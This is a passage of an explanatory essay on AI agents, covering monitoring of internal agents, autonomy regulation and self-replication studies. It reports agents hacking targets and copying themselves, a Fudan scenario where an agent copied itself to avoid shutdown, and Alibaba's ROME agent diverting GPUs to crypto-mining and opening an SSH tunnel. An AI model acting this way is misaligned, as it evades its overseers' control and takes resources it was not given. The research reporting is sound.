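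Anthropic said that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Claude, the company's AI model, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic said that no area it measured was fully autonomous.

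An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

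People could not approve each step at this scale. If each decision took a person 10 seconds, a billion decisions would take about 2.8 million hours, a month's work for more than 17,000 full-time staff. Anthropic has kept people in charge of the work as a whole but relies on software to watch the individual steps. Readers can't tell from the published figures how well that works, because a count of blocked actions leaves out any harmful ones that the software let through.

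### Where mistakes are expensive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed case against Gwern's prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under the control of people and organisations. They agree with Gwern that requiring a person to approve every action is a problem, because the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. But they consider such approval only one extreme form of control.

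There are many other safeguards. An auditor can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. A company can give an agent access only to the files and machines its job requires, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that halts it when some measure passes a limit. The administrator could let the program run freely on a copy of the server and approve only the final result. That would take her a few minutes instead of 50, which would eliminate much of the economic pressure to remove her from the process.

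Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies will limit autonomy for their own sake wherever errors could do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly each improved version could go on the road and gather data. Waymo, the most cautious of the companies they compare, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

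They apply the same reasoning to misinterpreted goals, arguing that an agent has to behave well when little is at stake before people give it more autonomy. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws. Its owner would then shut it down and have it redesigned, long before anyone gave such a system control of anything important.

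Regulators reinforce these incentives in some industries. Aviation authorities hold AI to existing safety standards. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, financial regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. Companies that must pay for their agents' mistakes, or insure against them, have a similar reason to restrict what the agents can do.

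These are good reasons to expect few unsupervised agents in hospitals and cockpits. They are weaker reasons to expect few in software, where a failed test does little harm and programmers can usually undo a mistake. Companies are also giving agents the most freedom in software. The most capable agents run inside the AI companies too, often before customers can reject them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test.

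The market argument also assumes that whoever deploys a careless agent suffers the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries where this was not so, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Safety in those industries improved only after regulators forced companies to pay for the harm they caused. They concede that social media has had the same problem, because harms are hard to trace to a particular product. An intrusion by an agent could be just as hard to trace if the agent hides its origin. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies have some of the strongest reasons to remove people from decisions.

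AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that outside controls are enough even if AI systems don't reliably pursue what people intend. The McKinsey figures partly support each side, since they rose quickly at large organisations, from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but barely changed at smaller ones. Both sides expect people to turn AI tools into agents, but they disagree about how well people will control them.

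### Restricting autonomy by law

If agents are the dangerous kind of AI and tools are mostly useful, governments could restrict agents and encourage tools. *LLMs as a planning overhang* objects that people will make agents anyway. It suggests instead speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on tools that plan. It warns that better planning tools would make the first powerful agents more dangerous, because someone could connect an agent to an excellent existing planner. But this policy would bring agents sooner so that the first ones are weaker, and it would mean giving up on restricting agents before anyone has tried.

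Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes restrictions on AI in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. They would fall most heavily on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would leave systems with only one or two of these properties comparatively free. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and a chatbot can be general without being very autonomous.

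He proposes a legal cap on computing power of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Obligations would be lighter for systems that clearly don't combine all three.

A cap on computing power is comparatively easy to check, because large training runs need large data centres. But it doesn't distinguish tools from agents, since putting a loop around a model takes no extra training. The cap would also need agreement among countries, because a company that obeyed it alone would fall behind competitors that didn't. Liability addresses the loop directly by making autonomy expensive for whoever sells it, but a court can enforce it only against someone who can be identified and can pay.

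### Replication as a red line

Some scientists have proposed a narrower rule that would forbid particular abilities. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, Russell and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed a statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Under its first red line, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

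The rule covers what a model is able to do, so a model that could copy itself without help would break it even if it had never tried to. This makes the rule easier to test, but it also makes it easier for developers to break by accident, because the ability comes from general skill with computers, which they are trying to improve.

At first, AI companies also treated replication as a risk in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated signs that a model could replicate and adapt on its own as grounds for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, put the ability to survive and replicate without help at its highest risk level. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented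 hardware.

All three companies then gave replication less weight. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint that called for further evaluation but did not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind dropped its threshold in February 2025 and added levels for reasoning that might help a model undermine human control. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics without the fixed safety requirements of its main categories. All three frameworks kept or introduced thresholds for AI that can speed up AI research.

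A company might sensibly watch for other dangerous skills instead of replication, because a copy does little harm without them. But the change also meant that the companies relaxed their commitments on replication while their models were getting better at the tasks it involves. Each company sets its own red lines and can move them whenever it revises its policy.

### When anyone can download the model

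A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can watch how customers use the model and close an account that runs a dangerous agent. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither. Users can run the model in a loop or train it to stop refusing certain requests. If the company later finds a flaw, it can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

The number of users matters as much as their average caution. Suppose 100 groups download a model, and each is 99 per cent likely to use it only as a tool. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 such groups, it is about 0.004 per cent. The prediction that people will not build agents could therefore be false even if nearly everyone uses the model only as a tool. Most of the exceptions would be harmless, such as an agent that books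 travel, but the same arithmetic applies to the rarer groups that want a program to spread.

A ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that malicious groups can ignore licensing rules, and that inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They also think a ban would do harm, because if many products depended on a few models, one flaw could expose them all to attack. They prefer to strengthen the systems that a rogue agent or a criminal would attack, and to give defenders wide access to AI, which LeCun's "AI police" would also need.

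They acknowledge, however, that open releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control, even though they promote competition and help defenders if AI remains a normal technology. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course, though with open weights a change can only affect later releases.

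## Whether AI systems can copy themselves

LeCun's side also predicts that AI systems will not copy themselves. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, but in that case people make the copies. Self-replication means a system makes a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy can do the same. Computer worms do this with small files. An AI agent has to obtain weights that may be hundreds of gigabytes in size, find hardware that can run them, and start both the model and the harness that lets it act.

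Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks that involved gaining resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to unexpected problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers warned that these results didn't rule out replication by the next generation of models.

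### The four parts of replication

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a more detailed set of tests called RepliBench. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four parts, wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to measure them, and tested five leading models on the tasks. The examples and results in the table come from the institute's own summary, *RepliBench*.

| Part | Example task | How the models did |
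| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company, including simulated email and text-message checks | Good at using such websites, but they all failed a simple identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Running on new machines | Install a copy that can then install the next copy | Struggled |
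| Persisting there | Set up software that controls a network of machines | Struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch |

The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. The standard suits tasks an agent can repeat without anyone noticing, such as filling in a form, better than it suits stealing weights, where one failed attempt may alert the owner.

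An agent that can do each part of self-replication separately may still fail at the full process. If it succeeded at each of the four parts 80 per cent of the time, and the parts were independent, it would complete all four only 41 per cent of the time. UK AISI therefore claims that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that passing them all shows a model can.

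The scores may also understate what the models could do, because a model that is able to do a task can still score low if it is unwilling to. Some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, and some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on.

The institute reported in December 2025 that models' success rates on these tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources.

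### Copying from start to finish

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence in a single task. They put 32 language models into the same harness and told each agent to copy itself to another machine, without telling it how. The agent had to log in to that machine, install any missing software, transfer its code and weights, and start both the model and the harness. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran and answered queries.

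Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves in at least one of their ten trials. The smallest of the eleven had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

Those percentages are rough. By the usual statistical standard, one success in ten trials is compatible with a true rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent, and seven in ten with a rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. The models with 123 billion parameters also came from a different company than those with 14 billion, so size wasn't the only difference. But one success is enough to show that a model can do the task, and eleven models succeeded at least once.

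Pan and colleagues recorded the agents' plans and commands. An agent typically explored the machine to identify its own components, then wrote a plan and revised it when something went wrong. Some agents did things the researchers had not expected, such as killing other programs that got in their way or scanning the system for useful information.

The setup also made copying much easier for the agents. The target was another container on the same physical server, which they could already reach and which had basic software installed. They also had access to their own weights, because Pan and his colleagues deliberately chose open-weight models. An agent that runs on a closed model can copy its harness, but the copy still depends on the company's servers and stops when the company switches them off.

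This may explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged the risk from their own, more capable models to be minimal. Both companies tested skills separately and found their models had few of the key ones. Pan and his colleagues object that neither company published enough about its harness for others to check the result, and a better harness can make a weak model look much stronger. The difference in tasks matters at least as much, since none of the Fudan agents had to steal weights from a guarded data centre.

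An online critique of the group's first study, from December 2024, makes a similar distinction. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* concludes that the agents plausibly crossed the red line against self-replication, because they copied their weights and harness and adjusted to errors. It adds that they didn't technically meet METR's stricter threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation.

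### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, made the task harder by requiring its agents to break into the target before copying anything to it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes tests in which an agent had to find a security flaw in a web application, obtain login details, and start a model on the compromised machine with a copy of its own harness and instructions.

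| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (Alibaba) | Qwen | 6–19% |

Opus 4.6's 81 per cent is not strictly a rate of self-replication, because the model it installed was a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download. Opus passed on its harness and instructions, but its own weights stayed with Anthropic. The Qwen agents did copy their own weights, and the smaller one needed only a single A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. It did better than the larger one, which belongs to an earlier version of Qwen, so model size alone is a poor guide to this ability.

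A successful copy could attack another machine and make more copies. After Opus's first step, the chain would therefore depend on how well the Qwen model can break into machines. A copy that succeeds in a third of its attempts needs an average of three attempts to make each new copy. If defenders usually remove it before the third attempt, the chain dies out.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that the agents had instructions to replicate and the tools to do it, and that Palisade had deliberately made the targets vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". But Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that the world is fast nearing a point at which nobody could switch off a rogue AI, Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another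 Machine*.

O'Reilly's objection better reflects what these tests establish. Ladish's warning depends on copies surviving while defenders look for them, and a success rate against a deliberately weak server is little evidence of that. But many real machines are also badly protected, and a replicator could choose the easiest ones.

### Small models on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports the company's main claim, that small models might, within months, be able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes.

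Zhou and Freeman tested the steps separately. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, had to set up software for running a model on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, from a small hobbyist computer to a Google data-centre chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

They also let each agent leave notes for the next. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. The 84 per cent figure comes from the best of several attempts, so it is not typical. Still, copies that pass on what they have learned would have the inheritance that natural selection requires, and they could improve without anyone retraining the weights.

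Another experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. The team spread Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers and passed its results to the next. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three seconds. Anthropic estimates that at similar speeds, Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new devices, and the smaller Qwen model would need 28 to 51 hours. By comparison, an ordinary worm can infect tens of thousands of machines within minutes.

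The last step was spreading through a network. The team simulated eight Android devices, left each one accessible without a password, and started an agent on the network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of its five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence on its own.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, however. It takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for such devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target. The small models could fit on the devices but couldn't reliably carry out the whole sequence, which GLM-5.2 could manage. Tom's Hardware rightly stresses that nobody has shown a small model replicating independently across household hardware.

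Anthropic acknowledges this gap. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes it as saying that "for now, the floor and the ceiling do not cross". The floor is the smallest model that can do the job, and the ceiling is the largest that the devices can run. Anthropic also calls its network result an upper bound on real-world success, because the test made breaking in trivial.

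The company expects the gap to close soon. It projects that models with up to about 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a measure of general ability, and assumes that skill at replication keeps pace with that measure. The Fudan results give this assumption some support, since only models above a certain general score succeeded there. But a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would pass only the simplified test, with its open entrances, and might still be unable to get past real security or survive for months on other people's televisions.

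### Size, computing power and exaggeration

Sceptics have mostly objected that models are too big to move around and need too much computing power. An expert named Watkins told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's monitored network would create suspicious traffic. He considers self-replication infeasible for now for anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos.

Size is a greater obstacle to copying the most capable models than to copying small ones. If each parameter takes up two bytes, a model with 27 billion parameters fills 54 gigabytes, which a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second could send in six hours. A one-terabyte model would take more than four and a half days over the same connection. Even six hours of continuous uploading from a television, however, is unusual enough for an internet provider to notice.

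Anthropic adds that an infected device could download the weights from a public repository instead of receiving them from another infected device, and that some infected devices could do other work without running a model. Obtaining the weights is therefore hardly an obstacle for an open-weight model. A closed model would first have to get past the defences around its own weights, and the models in RepliBench struggled with that step.

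An agent might also spread without copying its model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that agents such as OpenClaw are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. An agent could copy these files to another machine almost instantly and keep using the same model over the internet. But whoever runs the model could cut off all the copies by closing their accounts, which would not work on a copy with its own weights.

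Scarce computing power is a more serious obstacle to self-replication. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control), infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly Android TV boxes. Anthropic estimates that if every 15 devices in such a network ran one copy of Gemma, there would be about 133,000 copies. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips used in AI data centres. A frontier laboratory has many thousands of H100s, so a replicator of this kind would have far less computing power than the laboratory.

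Such a replicator could still be a nuisance, or worse. Kimwolf's operators used their boxes to overwhelm websites with traffic, which required no intelligence on the devices. Anthropic also suggests that replicators might go after better hardware, including data-centre processors. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the researchers say they don't know what form replication would take. They mention a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, a skilled model that quickly breaks into data centres, and one that cheats people out of computing credits. Their experiments are relevant only to the slow version.

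Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", he said, according to Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the warning, which concerns open-weight models that compete with its own closed ones. But it also published the figures that make the threat look modest, including the 40 H100s and the days it takes to set up one copy.

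Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the possibility was worth considering but treated the post as more of a hypothetical than a prediction. She said nobody yet knows how likely it is, and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He said an AI could act as a worm and improvise new ways of hijacking devices as it spread, and that there might be no single place to shut it down.

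### Whether copies would outrun removal

Without a central off switch, defenders would have to find and clean infected machines one by one. The number of copies grows only if copying outpaces removal. If each copy makes new ones at an average rate c per day, and defenders remove copies at a rate r per day, the number after t days is:

N(t) = N(0) · e^((c − r)t)

The growth figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for a self-replicating AI. Suppose the number of copies doubles every 3 days when nobody removes any. The copying rate is then ln(2)/3, or about 0.231 a day. The table starts with 100 copies and varies only the removal rate.

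| Removal rate per day | What happens to the population | Copies after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Doubles every 3 days | About 102,000 |
| 0.10 | Doubles every 5 days | About 5,100 |
| 0.20 | Doubles every 22 days | About 250 |
| 0.25 | Halves every 37 days | About 57 |

A small change in removal can therefore decide whether the population grows or dies out. At a removal rate of 0.20, defenders remove about 18 per cent of copies a day, and the population still grows slowly. At 0.25, they remove about 22 per cent a day and the population shrinks, but it takes more than a month to halve.

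The clean-up of Mirai, a botnet of household devices that caused major disruption in 2016, gives some idea of what defenders can achieve. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, when internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notice. At a constant pace, those figures imply removal rates of 0.18 and 0.096 a day. The faster rate would stop a population that takes 4 days or more to double, but not one that doubles every 3 days.

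Mirai was also comparatively easy to remove, because restarting a device erased it. An AI that stored gigabytes of weights might survive a restart, but it would be easier to spot. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic*, the study recommends watching for multi-gigabyte transfers between household devices and banning factory-set passwords, as British law already does. Anthropic did not test how human defenders would respond.

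How fast copies would spread in practice is just as uncertain. Anthropic estimates that the 9-billion-parameter model would take one to two days per copy and that the infected population would double within a few days. An unreliable model would spread more slowly. If each copy made one attempt every two days and always succeeded, the population would double every two days. If only a third succeeded, as with the smaller Qwen model in Palisade's tests, doubling would take 4.8 days. At that success rate, removal at Mirai's faster rate would make the population shrink.

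Splitting a model across many devices also makes it more fragile. At a removal rate of 0.18, a single TV box has about an 84 per cent chance of lasting the day, but 15 boxes have only about a 7 per cent chance of all lasting that long. A copy of Gemma on 15 boxes would usually lose some of its layers within a day and stop working unless spare boxes held the same layers.

Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent work at the fastest estimated speed, but the copies would share that work by running at the same time. If the number of copies doubled every 3 days and none were removed, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or nine weeks. This calculation also assumes that there is always another vulnerable device to infect. In practice, growth would slow as these ran out, and attackers and defenders would both change their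 methods.

### Copying without being told to

In nearly all these experiments, someone told the agent to replicate or spread, so the results measure whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so without being told to. Pan and colleagues tested whether an agent would in one scenario, where an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself elsewhere to keep pursuing its long-term goal.

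The argument about instrumental goals predicts this result, but the researchers built the scenario to test for it, with a goal that shutdown would frustrate and an available escape route. UK AISI said in December 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate, Transformer reports. The two findings are compatible if "spontaneously" means in ordinary use, where agents seldom face a choice between shutdown and escape.

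As of October 2026, no one had confirmed a case of an AI spreading by itself outside a test. Anthropic said that month that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. The company still expects a future with agents on all kinds of hardware, including some agents outside human control, but acknowledges that this prediction goes beyond its experiments.

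Watkins thinks the more realistic danger in the near term is criminals using AI agents to speed up their existing attacks. A criminal could instruct an open-weight model to spread, as researchers did in these tests. If its copies multiplied faster than defenders removed them, the person who released it might be no more able to stop it than anyone else.

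## Whether AI and people would compete for resources

Even without copying itself onto somebody else's machine, AI could compete with people by using up things they need. LeCun and those who agree with him don't expect this either. Two owls in the same wood compete because both hunt mice, while an owl and a deer largely ignore each other. On this view, AI and people are like the owl and the deer, because software doesn't eat, drink or need somewhere to sleep.

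That is right about food, but AI runs on chips in buildings, and these depend on resources that people also use to grow food and heat houses.

| Resource | What AI needs it for | Who else wants it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Running and cooling the chips | Households, factories, railways |
| Chips | Training and running models | Makers of phones, cars and computers |
| Land | Data centres and the power plants that supply them | Farmers, house builders |
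| Water | Cooling data centres and some power plants | Farms and towns |
| Money | Buying all of the above | Everyone |

### What data centres use now

The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Both figures include data centres that store email and stream films, so AI accounts for only part of each.

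The share is much higher in some places. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. This demand can make other users pay more. PJM, which runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power plants. Its independent market monitor calculated that demand from data centres, including ones not yet built, added about $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26. Data centres also compete with other buyers for chips. In December 2025, the memory maker Micron said it would stop selling its Crucial products to consumers to supply bigger customers in faster-growing markets, chiefly data centres.

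Companies, rather than AI systems, now compete with other users for electricity and chips. The companies buy these because customers want to use AI, and they outbid households much as a new aluminium smelter might. No AI system is known to be buying power for its own purposes. But these figures do refute the claim that AI and people need different things.

How much the overlap matters depends on how far demand grows. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place produces roughly 1 gigawatt-hour a year, so supplying all the data centres projected for 2030 would take about 945,000 hectares, an area equal to 0.06 per cent of the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. But the agency's projection implies growth of nearly 15 per cent a year. If that rate continued after 2030, data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024 within about 25 years, and an area of solar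 panels equal to all cropland within about 55. Nobody forecasts this, and rising prices would slow the growth long before then. The calculation shows only that a resource that is plentiful now can become scarce if one user's demand keeps growing.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have a standard reason to think that people could do well alongside far more productive machines. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour on designs or on bread:

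| | Designs per hour | Loaves per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI system is better at both baking and designing, but it gives up 5 designs for each loaf it bakes. The person gives up only half a design per loaf, and so has a comparative advantage in baking. If they trade at 2 designs a loaf, the person can bake 2 loaves in an hour and trade them for 4 designs, where an hour of designing would have produced 1. The AI system's owner gets the 2 loaves for 4 designs, instead of giving up 10 to have the system bake them.

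This result assumes that the AI system's time is scarce. If its owner can run more copies whenever there is more work, the limit becomes the land and electricity the copies use, which people also need.

Suppose a person farms one hectare, grows 1 unit of food a day and needs 1 unit to live. An AI operator could cover the same hectare with solar panels and servers and earn the equivalent of 5 units a day. If the farmer owns the land, any rent between 1 and 5 leaves both of them better off. At a rent of 3, she can buy her food and have 2 left over, and the operator also keeps 2.

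Now suppose she rents the hectare from a landlord. She eats everything she grows, so she has nothing left to offer as rent. Even if she doubled her harvest, she could offer at most 1 unit a day, while the operator could offer up to 5. She loses the land and has only her labour to sell. If a machine could do her day's work for 0.3 units, the operator won't pay her more than that. Both are still better off than if they didn't trade, as in Ricardo's argument, but she can't live on 0.3 units a day.

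The landowner is safer, but she may not get rich. If operators want every hectare, some land will stay in farming only if a day's harvest sells for as much as a day's computing earns. The price of food then rises fivefold. Even at the full rent of 5, she can buy only 1 unit of food, the same amount she grew before. People who own no land must pay the higher price from whatever wage they have.

The usual historical warning is the decline of working horses. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but a tractor did the work for less than it cost to feed and stable them. The comparison is incomplete because people, unlike horses, can use property and politics to claim a share of what machines produce.

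### Property, taxes and law

In the example, a 20 per cent tax on the operator's 5 units would raise 1 unit a day, enough to feed the farmer who lost her land. The operator would keep 4, and the hectare would still produce far more than it did as a farm. Whether she starves therefore depends on who owns the land and who gets the tax, not on how productive the AI is. Governments could also reserve land for farming, make data centres pay for the power plants they need, or put households first when electricity runs short.

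These protections need continuing political support. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for labour and taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would depend on its citizens less. It would not necessarily serve them worse, since some states with large oil revenues have shared them widely, but the risk is a reason to set up such a tax before people lose their bargaining power.

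Property rights also do much more to protect people from the owners of AI than from AI that nobody controls, because property law assumes that someone can be held responsible for a breach. An AI system can't currently own land in its own name, so every buyer is legally a person or company that a court can fine. That helps little if an agent has escaped its owner's control and pays its bills through false identities or human accomplices.

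The harm in the farming example doesn't require a machine that wants land. The operator could be an ordinary company with an obedient AI system, and the farmer would be no better off. LeCun can fairly answer that this is a dispute among people. His phrase "not a species that competes with us" would be true of such a system, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who had been priced out.

### Whether an advanced AI would leave the Earth alone

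Some people accept that a very advanced AI might seek enormous amounts of energy but think it would get that energy in space. They argue that it would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth, because machines don't need air, the asteroids contain plenty of metal, and the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. His 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that an AI would need a reason to leave resources for people, even if it could easily spare them. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce its energy by a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault,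 the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault can easily afford that, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

Yudkowsky also considers whether people could buy the sunlight. Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit even if he wanted one, because he can get biscuits for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI would have no reason to trade people the energy they need to live if it could use less energy to produce whatever they offered in return. The farming example has the same limit, with land in place of sunlight.

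His reply refutes the claim that abundance alone would protect people. But it depends on the AI having unlimited wants, since one with enough energy could leave the gap without losing anything it cared about. Yudkowsky expects developers to train systems to keep working on hard problems until they solve them, and such systems might always have a use for more energy. He also assumes that nobody can stop the AI. People already have the sunlight, so the AI would have to take it from them. Arnault won't give a stranger $77, but he doesn't take $77 from the stranger's wallet either, partly because of the law.

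Paul Christiano, however, has argued that an AI with even very slight concern for people might spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. Many rich people do give away far more than one part in 2 billion of their wealth. An AI trained on human writing might pick up that much concern, but nobody knows how to check whether it has, or whether it would understand "sparing people" the way people do.

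The abundance argument also leaves out the early stages. An AI can't reach the asteroids without rockets, factories and power plants, and those are on Earth. During that period it would need the same resources people use now, however much energy it might find later.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

These arguments are about systems far beyond today's. Current agents provide some evidence on the narrower question of whether they take resources that nobody told them to take. An agent might do so because it has acquired the aim of gaining resources, or as a side effect of its task or training. An agent with that aim should gather resources even in unrelated tasks, collect more than it needs and try to keep what it collects, whereas a side effect should vary with the task and stop when the task ends.

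The best-known case is ROME, an agent built by teams at the Chinese company Alibaba, which reached the news in March 2026. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, says they trained it by reinforcement learning on software tasks in sandboxes. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, the use of computers to earn digital coins by doing long calculations.

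The developers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent itself had started the commands. It had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to mining cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer get past the firewall.

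Mining and tunnelling were not requested in any task or needed to complete one. This makes ROME better evidence of disposition than the replication tests, in which researchers told the agents what to do. It was also a case of competition for resources, because the mining took computing power from the training run and raised the company's costs. The team said the behaviour recurred but gave no rate, so it could have happened in one episode in a hundred or one in a million.

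*Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which combines both explanations. Mining would be instrumental if its purpose was to get money for another goal, but coins don't help fix a bug, and the paper describes no attempt to spend any. A side effect seems more likely. If ROME once started a miner during an attempt that scored well, training would have reinforced the mining too. ROME could have learned how to mine from public code. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know what the agent wrote just before it started mining, whose wallet received the coins and whether mining became more common as training went on.

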